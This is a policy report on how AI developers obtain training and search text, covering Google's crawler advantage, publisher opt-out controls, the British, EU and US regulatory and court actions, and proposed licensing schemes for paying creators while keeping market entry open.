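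When developers pay by the crawl, the price depends on how much text they collect, not on how many customers they have. Chowdhury uses $0.002 per page as an example of what a site might charge a training crawler. At that price, collecting as many pages as Common Crawl's October 2026 release would cost about $4.3 million. A well-funded startup could afford this, but a volunteer group like EleutherAI probably couldn't.

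The named buyers in the newer schemes pay for text to use in search and answers, so the schemes have so far helped companies building AI search more than those training models. A startup that wants to train on a newspaper's archive will usually still have to negotiate with the newspaper.

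## Does Google's search crawler give it an advantage?

Google needs fewer licences than its rivals because hardly any publisher can risk blocking Googlebot, which collects pages for both Google Search and Google's AI. Since 2023 publishers have been able to refuse the use of their content to train Google's Gemini models. But until 2026 they couldn't keep their articles out of the AI answers in Google's search results without damaging their ordinary listings. Google's advantage is therefore probably larger in answering questions about current events than in pretraining.

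### Why blocking Googlebot costs so much

A newspaper loses almost nothing by blocking GPTBot from its report on a bridge closure, but if it blocks Googlebot, people who search for news about the bridge will mostly find other newspapers.

Chowdhury compares how many pages each company's crawlers fetch for every visitor the company sends to a site. In mid-2026 Google fetched about five, Perplexity about 190 and OpenAI several hundred. These figures come from Cloudflare and may overstate the ratios for chatbots, because visits from apps often carry no record of where they began. Google also supplies about 88% of referral traffic, so sites would risk losing far more visitors by blocking its crawler than by blocking any other company's.

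### What Google-Extended covers

Google-Extended is a name that a site can list in robots.txt, but it has no crawler of its own. Google says its existing crawlers still fetch the pages, and the entry only controls how Google uses them. Disallowing Google-Extended keeps a site's pages from being used to train future Gemini models. It also stops the Gemini app, and companies that use Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service, from drawing on the pages to support their answers. Because one entry controls both uses, a newspaper that wants the Gemini app to cite its articles must also allow training on them.

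Google-Extended does not keep a page out of AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, or out of AI Mode, a version of Search that works like a chatbot. In 2025 Google's *AI features*, a page of technical documentation, directed publishers to older settings instead. Some of these shorten or remove the extract under a page's link, in ordinary results as well as in AI answers. Another, noindex, removes the page from Search.

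In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's search case against Google that the company's search division could train its AI even on text that publishers had withheld through Google-Extended. A document shown in court indicated that opt-outs had removed 80 billion tokens from a collection of 160 billion. If that collection was typical, the search division could use about twice as much text as Gemini's developers.

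Google began testing a new setting for AI answers in Search in June 2026, and it was available worldwide by 1 September (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*). The setting does not affect training, according to Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*. A publisher therefore needs at least two settings to refuse all of Google's AI uses.

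| What the publisher refuses | Setting | What else it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Training of Gemini and of the models behind AI answers in Search | Google-Extended | A place in the Gemini app's live answers |
| AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover, Google's news feed | Search generative AI control | Links and visitors from those features |
| Google Search as a whole | noindex | All visitors from Google Search |

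The new setting protects a publisher's text much better than its traffic. If the newspaper withdraws its bridge report, Google can write the same summary from another paper's article, and it will still appear above the newspaper's link. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks to publishers' sites by 39.8%. A publisher that opts out on its own would probably still lose many of those clicks, along with any it used to get from links inside the summaries. Opting out makes more sense for an investigation that nobody else has published, at least until other sites repeat its findings.

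Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that AI features make people more satisfied with Search and that people now search more often. AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users. More searches could make up for some of the lost clicks, but the announcement gives no figures for how many visitors publishers receive.

### How many more pages does Googlebot see?

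The published measurements come from Cloudflare, which can see which crawlers visit the sites it serves. *Google's AI advantage*, by Palmieri and Hufnagel, reports Cloudflare's comparison of how many different pages each crawler reached over two months ending around January 2026. Search Engine Journal reports an earlier count for October and November 2025. The table shows how many pages Googlebot reached for each page another crawler reached.

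| Crawler | October–November 2025 | Two months to about January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPTBot | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Microsoft's Bingbot | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Apple's Applebot | not reported | 14.9 |
| PerplexityBot | about 190 | 167 |
| Common Crawl's CCBot | not reported | 714 |

By mid-2026, Cloudflare estimated that Google had about twice as much access to information as the leading AI companies, according to Chowdhury. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers and wants regulators to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so it has an interest in showing a large gap.

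These ratios are also a poor measure of what publishers permit. Google's ratio to ClaudeBot fell from 4.8 to 1.7 within months, and it's unlikely that so many sites unblocked ClaudeBot in that time. Anthropic may have crawled more, or the two samples may have differed. Bingbot reached fewer pages than GPTBot in both periods, even though far fewer sites block it, so the ratios evidently depend heavily on how much each company chooses to crawl. CCBot's share is tiny partly because Common Crawl takes only a sample of each site.

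Block counts are better evidence of Google's special position. Among Cloudflare customers using its AI crawler controls between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites blocked other popular AI crawlers as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. These customers are more hostile to crawlers than the average site owner, but most still allow Googlebot.

It is less clear how much the extra pages improve Google's models. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, removing opted-out sites made little difference to small models. Google has also promised not to train Gemini on pages withheld through Google-Extended. The pages matter more for live answers, because many news publishers block AI crawlers.

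### What regulators have done

Britain has gone furthest. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set binding rules for the company. On 3 June, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) set out rules for publishers' content, most of which took effect on 3 December.

Google must now let publishers withhold their pages from AI training and from live AI answers, both inside and outside Search. It must not lower a publisher's ranking for refusing. It must also credit its sources clearly and show publishers how users engage with their content in AI answers. The rules apply to what Google shows people in Britain, wherever the publisher is based. Google has until 3 March 2027 to add a control that lets publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in Search.

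Google had objected to much of this. In January it warned in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* against "breaking Search" with controls that would fragment it. Google later told the CMA that the rules could restrict it more heavily than its "close AI rivals". It also argued that if publishers could allow their content to be used in live answers but not in training, they would get traffic from AI products without contributing to them.

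The complaint about rivals is partly fair, since the CMA's rules don't bind OpenAI. But publishers can already block OpenAI's crawlers without leaving Google Search. The CMA did not require separate settings for training and live answers in the Gemini app, so publishers still have to accept or refuse both together.

Google eventually confirmed that it could provide controls for individual pages. It also said that, for models used only for AI answers in Search, it could exclude text that publishers withhold through Google-Extended from fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular task. This would close much of the gap that Collins described. But Google can't remove text that is already in a model, and the CMA doesn't require it to.

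Under the rules, Google may not pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open-source datasets that contain the site's articles. Publishers wanted the CMA to forbid this. The CMA refused because anyone can use such datasets, which is reasonable if the aim is to remove an advantage that only Google has. However, opting out at Google protects a newspaper less if its old articles are in a dataset such as FineWeb.

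Publishers also asked the CMA to speed up work on fair payment terms. The CMA says it will watch whether Google signs more licences and propose further measures if needed. Two days after the rules took effect, it is too early to tell whether they have improved publishers' bargaining position.

Rival search and AI companies may gain less than publishers do. In March, *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2026) criticised the CMA's whole package of proposals for doing little to give competitors important data or let them buy search results. *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026) reports that the CMA later added a duty to share some data with third-party services. A better opt-out doesn't give a startup any pages, but it may lead publishers to treat Google and the startup more alike.

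The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. The investigation also covers YouTube, where Google can train on videos that its terms prevent competing developers from using. Google replied that the case could stifle innovation in a highly competitive market. The investigation was still under way when the CMA announced its decision in June 2026. The new opt-out may help Google's defence on search, but it does not cover YouTube.

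### The American cases

US judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, and to sell them search results. The shared data include parts of Google's index, such as page addresses and the time of the last crawl, and information about how people use Search, but not the text of the pages. A competitor could learn that an article exists but would still need the publisher's permission, or at least a crawler the publisher hasn't blocked, to fetch it.

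The government asked Mehta to make Google offer publishers an opt-out from AI, but he declined. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to suspend the data sharing during the appeal.

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued Google in Washington in September 2025. It alleges that Google requires publishers to supply text for AI answers as a condition of appearing in Search. Penske said that about 20% of the Google searches linking to its sites showed an AI Overview, and that its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. Google called the claims meritless and said that AI Overviews send visitors to a greater variety of sites.

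Penske's suit rests on Google's power over search, so unlike the copyright cases, it doesn't depend on whether training is fair use. But Penske has to persuade a court that AI answers are separate from search, and that Google demands content for them in exchange for listing a site. Google told the CMA that Search is one integrated product. The worldwide opt-out now makes it harder to argue that publishers have no choice, though it doesn't compensate them for earlier losses.

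### Why AI companies scrape Google's results

An AI company that a publisher has blocked can often find some of the publisher's text in Google's search results. Google has already fetched and ranked the pages, and it shows an extract from each. A chatbot answering a single question may need only a few good extracts, so scraping one page of results can replace a crawl of millions of pages. Extracts are much less useful for pretraining, which needs long texts in enormous quantities.

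Google has been reluctant to sell this access. According to testimony in the search case, OpenAI asked for it in 2024 and Google refused. Microsoft closed its general-purpose Bing search service for developers in August 2025 and pointed them to a more restricted product. SerpApi, a small American company, sells Google's results in a form that software can read. Its customers include makers of tools that track how websites rank.

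Google tries to stop such scraping with SearchGuard, a system that tests whether a visitor is a person. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi under the DMCA for getting around SearchGuard. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole complaint on 20 July 2026 because Google had not shown that SearchGuard protected copyrighted works, as the DMCA requires. Much of a results page is links and facts, and other people own most of the rest.

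Gonzalez Rogers gave Google 21 days to revise a narrow part of the case about pictures in Knowledge Panels, the information boxes beside some results. Google had to show that the pictures' owners had authorised the protection, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026). SerpApi, whose business depends on open access to the web, called the ruling a win "for all who depend on an open internet".

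Reddit has had more success with a similar claim. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others in New York. Reddit said it had published a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that Perplexity reproduced it within hours. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi to collect extracts of Reddit posts from Google's results and stored them in a database for its chatbot to consult.

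Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any person can read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. Reddit could also point to copyrighted posts of its own and to a contract that requires Google to protect Reddit's content, whereas Google's complaint had said little about the terms of its licences. The New York court decided only that Reddit's allegations are strong enough to go forward, and Reddit still has to prove them.

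If both rulings stand, scraping Google's results will be riskiest where they contain text from sites with detailed licensing contracts, such as Reddit. AI companies would then have to license that text from its owner, as Google already does. The New York judge accepted that Reddit might have lost income because SerpApi's tool left Perplexity with no reason to buy a licence. Macpherson and Tumadóttir include lawsuits like Google's among the methods that AI firms use to secure data "that used to be more democratically accessible".

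### Do Microsoft, Meta or others have the same power?

Microsoft comes closest to Google's position, since Bingbot also gathers pages for both search and AI training, and few sites block it. Other search engines, including DuckDuckGo, rely on Bing's results, so a site that blocks Bingbot loses visitors from those engines as well as from Bing. Still, most publishers could survive that loss. Microsoft told the CMA that making Google split its crawler would be disproportionate, and it may have been thinking of Bingbot too.

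Apple's Applebot has a similar double purpose, but it reaches far fewer pages, and Apple has no general search site that publishers depend on. Meta doesn't run a major web search engine, so sites can refuse its AI crawler without losing search traffic.

OpenAI and Anthropic use separate crawlers for training and search, so a publisher can appear in their chatbots' answers while refusing to supply training text. If chatbots one day send publishers as many readers as Google does, their search crawlers will become as hard to refuse as Google's. Publishers could still refuse to supply training text, as long as the companies keep the two crawlers separate.

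## Which policies could pay creators and keep entry open?

A statutory licence with a fee based on revenue comes closest to paying creators while keeping entry open. Any developer could train on published text without asking permission, and a startup with no sales would owe nothing. But the licence wouldn't give developers access to the text, so the startup would still need an archive to download from or publishers that allow its crawler.

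| Policy | Who pays? | Who is paid? | What must an entrant do before training? | What could go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Developers, and their users through prices | All rights holders it covers | Register and find the text | The regulator sets a bad fee |
| Voluntary collective licence | Developers that choose to buy | Members of the collective | Buy it, then deal with non-members | Big gaps, few buyers |
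| Exclusive right over training | Developers | Owners who agree to license | Get permission from every owner | Making the deals costs too much |
| One intermediary for all creators | Developers | Creators, by contribution | Agree terms with the intermediary | Nobody can measure contributions |
| Licence only for endangered text | Developers | Sites likely to close or block crawlers | Pay for the listed sites | Healthy sites pretend to be endangered |
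| Free training | Nobody | Nobody | Find the text | Fewer new works, more blocking |
| Antitrust after harm | Companies that lose in court | No creators | Nothing extra | The remedy comes too late |

### How a statutory licence would work

Peukert wants a public authority or a collecting society to run the licence. Developers could train on all copyrighted web material for a regulated fee. A body like the US Copyright Royalty Board, which sets some music royalties, would review the fee from time to time, using evidence on how much different kinds of data improve models. Collecting societies would pass the money on to large and small creators.

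An entrant would save the cost of finding copyright owners. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, reports that about 13% of in-copyright books in the EU are orphan works, whose owners nobody can find. Clearing the rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning.

The regulator would have to decide which revenue the fee applies to. Google earns money from AI answers partly through search advertising. A developer that gives its model away might owe nothing, while a cloud company earns a great deal by running it. A fee on the developer's sales alone would miss much of the value and favour companies that sell AI as part of another product.

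### How the European Parliament study reaches its result

In Peukert's model, the value of AI to its users is

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

where D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share that developers may use. The flow of new works enters through μ, the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that have gone out of date, up to a maximum of 1. With γ at 2.88, gaps in the data hurt more than proportionally. With m at 0.5, a shortage of new works hurts less than proportionally.

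The estimate of AI's value comes from a US survey of how much people would want to be paid to give it up. The estimate of the effect on creators comes from Unsplash, a photography site that released pictures for commercial AI use. Photographers whose pictures were included then uploaded about 21% less than other users. Administration takes 10% of royalties, the average for 19 European collecting societies.

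If developers pay nothing, μ drops to about 0.79 and A falls by 11%. Total benefit depends on the square of A, so it falls by about 21%, to $79.8 billion a year. Letting owners opt out reduces it further, to $73.9 billion, because developers then have less text and creators still get nothing. The two regimes with payment do better:

| Billions of dollars a year | Statutory licence | Licensing market |
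|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users, after what they pay | 96.7 | 54.9 |
| AI companies' income after royalties | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Creators' income after the cost of extra work | 0.003 | 32.2 |
| Administration | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Published total | 98.8 | 84.6 |
| Royalty as a share of AI sales, implied by the figures above | about 51% | about 97% |

The last row explains most of the result. The licensing market does badly because the model assumes that creators with equal bargaining power would take nearly all of the AI companies' revenue, which makes AI expensive for users. Actual deals give creators a much smaller share. OpenAI's five deals with reported prices cost about $80 million a year, under 1% of the $12 billion in annual revenue that Peukert uses for the company. Even if its other deals cost several times as much, OpenAI would still pay out far less of its revenue than the model assumes.

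The published totals also appear to subtract administrative costs twice. Subtracting them once would reduce the statutory licence's lead from $14.2 billion to about $10.6 billion.

Peukert calls the best royalty, half of sales, "modest", but a startup that also has to rent chips would struggle to pay it. The model leaves out computing costs. However, it also assumes very low AI revenue, about $2.25 billion a year in the United States before royalties, so the necessary percentage would fall as sales grew. If $2.4 billion in royalties were still enough when sales reached $48 billion, the rate would be 5%.

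The ranking of opt-outs is doubtful for text because the value of γ comes from LAION's image dataset. That value implies that losing 2% of works makes AI nearly 6% less valuable, but when Fan and colleagues removed 8% of the text from a training collection, their small models showed no clear drop in general performance.

Peukert's study can't show that a statutory licence keeps entry open, because it assumes the strength of competition. It sets the AI market at 0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect competition. Peukert finds that a fee slightly above the best level does less harm than one slightly below it, and advises regulators to err on the high side. A model that included newcomers with thin margins might not support that advice.

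### Why rights holders might refuse

In the simulation, creators as a group earn $3 million a year more than their extra costs under the statutory licence, and $32.2 billion more in the licensing market. Peukert intends the surplus under the statutory licence to be small, since the fee is supposed to pay only for new work. But the difference gives creators a reason to prefer bargaining for themselves.

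Under a compulsory licence, rights holders also lose the power to refuse. Peukert discusses objections from the 2001 court case against the file-sharing service Napster. Such a licence would have forced record companies to deal with a business that had profited from their music without consent, at a price they couldn't negotiate. Peukert replies that AI brings large benefits to society, that withdrawing works makes training data less representative, and that stronger bargaining power would harm everyone else more than it helped creators. This is a reasonable answer to a publisher holding out for more money, but a poor one to a novelist who wouldn't license their work for AI training at any price.

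Another reply is that the licence could cover only future works and leave claims over existing works intact. That licence would be easier for rights holders to accept but much less useful to an entrant, which would still face lawsuits over everything published before the law changed.

Some advocates for creators want a new exclusive right over AI training. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* calls it a "learnright" and expects market bargaining to divide revenue fairly. Supporters writing in Tech Policy Press like that the government would not have to set prices. They would also reward employees who report unauthorised use and set penalties well above the price of a licence. Of all the proposals, this one would be the hardest on newcomers, because they would need permission from every owner whose text they used, and a mistake could bankrupt them.

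### The case against paying for training text

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research centre, opposes charging for training text. In comments to the British government, it argues that no one can sensibly price a single work among billions. It says even Roald Dahl's complete works are a "drop in the ocean" of English writing, so making a deal could easily cost more than the text is worth to a model.

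Collective licences reduce the number of deals needed, but ICLE sees two problems with them. A voluntary collective leaves out independent creators who never join, and a mandatory one could become a monopoly with no price competition. The first problem is real, but the second is less serious for a statutory licence because a regulator sets the fee. The regulator still has to find a reasonable price without market prices as a guide.

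ICLE proposes letting developers train freely and giving creators stronger rights over what models produce. A creator could challenge an answer that closely resembled a protected work, and might receive a share of the revenue from it. People could also stop AI from imitating their voice or appearance. An entrant would have little to do before training, but would need good filters before launching a product. Newspapers would gain little, because a chatbot can report the facts in an article without using its wording.

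### Voluntary collective licences

Peukert lists existing voluntary licences from the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. The Internet Licensing Collective also offers one.

Voluntary collective licences suit an entrant that wants a lot of text quickly and can't afford negotiators. But a developer has little reason to buy one if a court would let it train for free. If training without permission is illegal, it can't rely on one alone, because rights holders who haven't joined the scheme can still sue. These licences are therefore a useful addition to either legal rule, but they aren't enough on their own.

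### Free training, with antitrust as a backstop

Broad fair use costs newcomers the least of any policy but pays creators nothing, so creators may produce less. Peukert cites four studies of stock-photo sites that each found that contributions fell by around 20% after a site opened its pictures to AI or began to accept AI-generated ones. None establishes why contributors cut back, and photographers who upload to a free site may not behave like newspapers with salaried reporters.

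Fair use also doesn't require anyone to keep a page open. Macpherson and Tumadóttir call publishers' blocks, licences and lawsuits "defensive enclosure", a reaction to AI companies that take text and send back few readers. If free training leads to more blocking, entrants could lose access to text they have a legal right to copy.

Governments could wait and use antitrust law if a few developers came to control the supply of text. This avoids setting fees for a problem that may never arise. However, antitrust cases can take years. The US government sued Google over search in 2020, and a court ordered the company to share data only in September 2025. Peukert argues that competition is hard to restore once a market has tipped towards one company, and exclusive data could speed this up. Antitrust makes sense as a complement to the other policies, but even a successful case wouldn't pay creators.

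### Does a licensing market punish originality?

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, reject both free training and ordinary licensing. In their model, a single AI company sets the prices and pays creators too little. This is the opposite of the problem in Peukert's European Parliament study, where creators with bargaining power charge too much.

Each creator's work is an imperfect attempt at the best answer to a user's question. Some of the error is the creator's own, and more effort reduces it. The rest comes from a trend or bias that creators share to different degrees. Original creators share little of it, but imitators share so much that their work mostly repeats what others have said.

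Suppose an original creator puts in effort h. This adds h to the value of the AI and costs the creator ch²/2, where c measures how expensive effort is. The net benefit to society, h − ch²/2, is largest at h = 1/c. But to get effort h, the AI company must pay ch per unit, or ch² in total. It therefore maximises h − ch² and buys only 1/(2c), half the ideal amount.

With a very large number of equally imitative creators, the company buys about 79% of the amount that would be best for society. Extra effort from imitators soon stops adding much, so the ideal amount is already low and the company gains less by buying below it. Purchases of original work fall further short of the ideal, a difference that Dai and colleagues call the "originality penalty". The term doesn't mean that original work gets a lower price.

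One proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators at once. It would pay each creator a price per unit of effort high enough to produce the ideal amount of effort, plus or minus a fixed sum. The fixed sums are necessary because the price alone can leave the AI company with no profit. In the simplest case, where every creator is original, creators would usually have to pay back some of the money.

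Dai and colleagues present this as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. The intermediary would have to know how original each creator is, which nobody can measure well, and it would probably need an exemption from antitrust law. The model also assumes that creators earn nothing from readers. Because it includes only one AI company, it can't show what happens to entrants. But it suggests that entrants are good for creators, since an AI company with rivals has less power to hold down the prices it pays them.

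The originality penalty also matters for a statutory licence. If the collecting society paid by the page, people could fill websites with AI-generated text and claim a share. Paying for original work would avoid this, but someone would have to judge what was original.

### A licence only for text that would disappear

A narrower proposal, contingent licensing, would apply only where the text is demonstrably valuable for training, its producer is likely to withdraw it unless paid, and voluntary deals are failing because they cost too much to make.

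Gearspace, a forum where sound engineers have exchanged technical advice for years, might qualify if AI answers took away its visitors. Its fee could be based on the cost of hosting, moderation and a small staff, and it could refuse the licence and negotiate its own deals. *The New York Times* wouldn't qualify because it has subscribers and can bargain for itself. Universities and government agencies wouldn't qualify either, because they publish for other reasons.

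This would be a light burden for entrants, who could train on most text free and pay standard fees for the rest. But a guaranteed payment might tempt owners of healthy sites to close their pages and claim the sites are in danger. The first condition is also hard to meet. Existing experiments remove whole categories of sites from the training data and often find small effects, so a single forum could rarely show that its text improves a general model. It would have a better chance of showing an effect in tests on its own subject.

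### Measures that keep text accessible

Separate crawlers for search and training, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, would let a publisher refuse one without losing the other. The publisher could block the training crawler itself, whereas the controls that Britain requires Google to offer rely on trusting the company's promises. Separation would reduce Google's advantage over a commercial entrant, but the entrant would get no new pages, and publishers might refuse every training crawler. It also works only if crawlers obey publishers' instructions, and Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a finding by TollBit, which helps websites charge AI companies, that 30% of scrapes violate robots.txt.

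Common Crawl is harder to fit into such a system because its crawler, CCBot, collects pages for everyone. A newspaper can't let CCBot in for linguists while keeping AI companies out. A second crawler, with copies reserved for approved researchers, would solve that problem for universities but wouldn't help startups.

Exemptions for archives could protect preservation in the same way. Since 2013, British law has allowed a few major libraries to copy the country's websites without permission, but readers generally have to view the copies on library premises. This preserves a record of newspapers that later close, without supplying text to AI developers. A commercial entrant would benefit only from a broader exemption that let archives share their copies with companies. Combining that exemption with a statutory licence would solve the licence's main problem, because archives would supply the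 text and companies would pay for it through the licence.

Research exemptions can help commercial entrants indirectly. Peukert proposes letting non-commercial researchers use everything for free, then charging a levy if their work leads to a product. A university group could build a model, and no levy would be due until a company was selling it. It would be hard to trace which products depend on which research, especially when researchers publish their models.

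Public collections avoid many of these disputes. In 2025 Harvard released Institutional Books, a set of 983,004 public-domain volumes from its library. OpenAI and Microsoft helped fund the work. The set's 242 billion tokens are nearly half as much text as OpenAI stored for GPT-3, but under 2% of FineWeb, and most of the text is old. No author can demand a fee for training on these books, but Harvard can restrict how its files are used, and a non-commercial condition would make them useful only to researchers. Kandpal and colleagues' Common Pile is more useful to a startup because its licences allow commercial use.

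The Public Interest Corpus, a project of the Authors Alliance and Northeastern University's library, is exploring how libraries could supply books for AI that serves the public. Including books still under copyright would make the collection much more current, but it would raise the copyright problem again. Courts are more likely to excuse copying for research than for a company's product, so researchers will probably benefit first.

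A government could also use public money to buy training rights to recent articles and release the text to everyone, so entrants would only have to download it. Publishers would charge a high price because they couldn't sell the training rights to those articles again. The government could also easily favour friendly newspapers when choosing which ones to pay.
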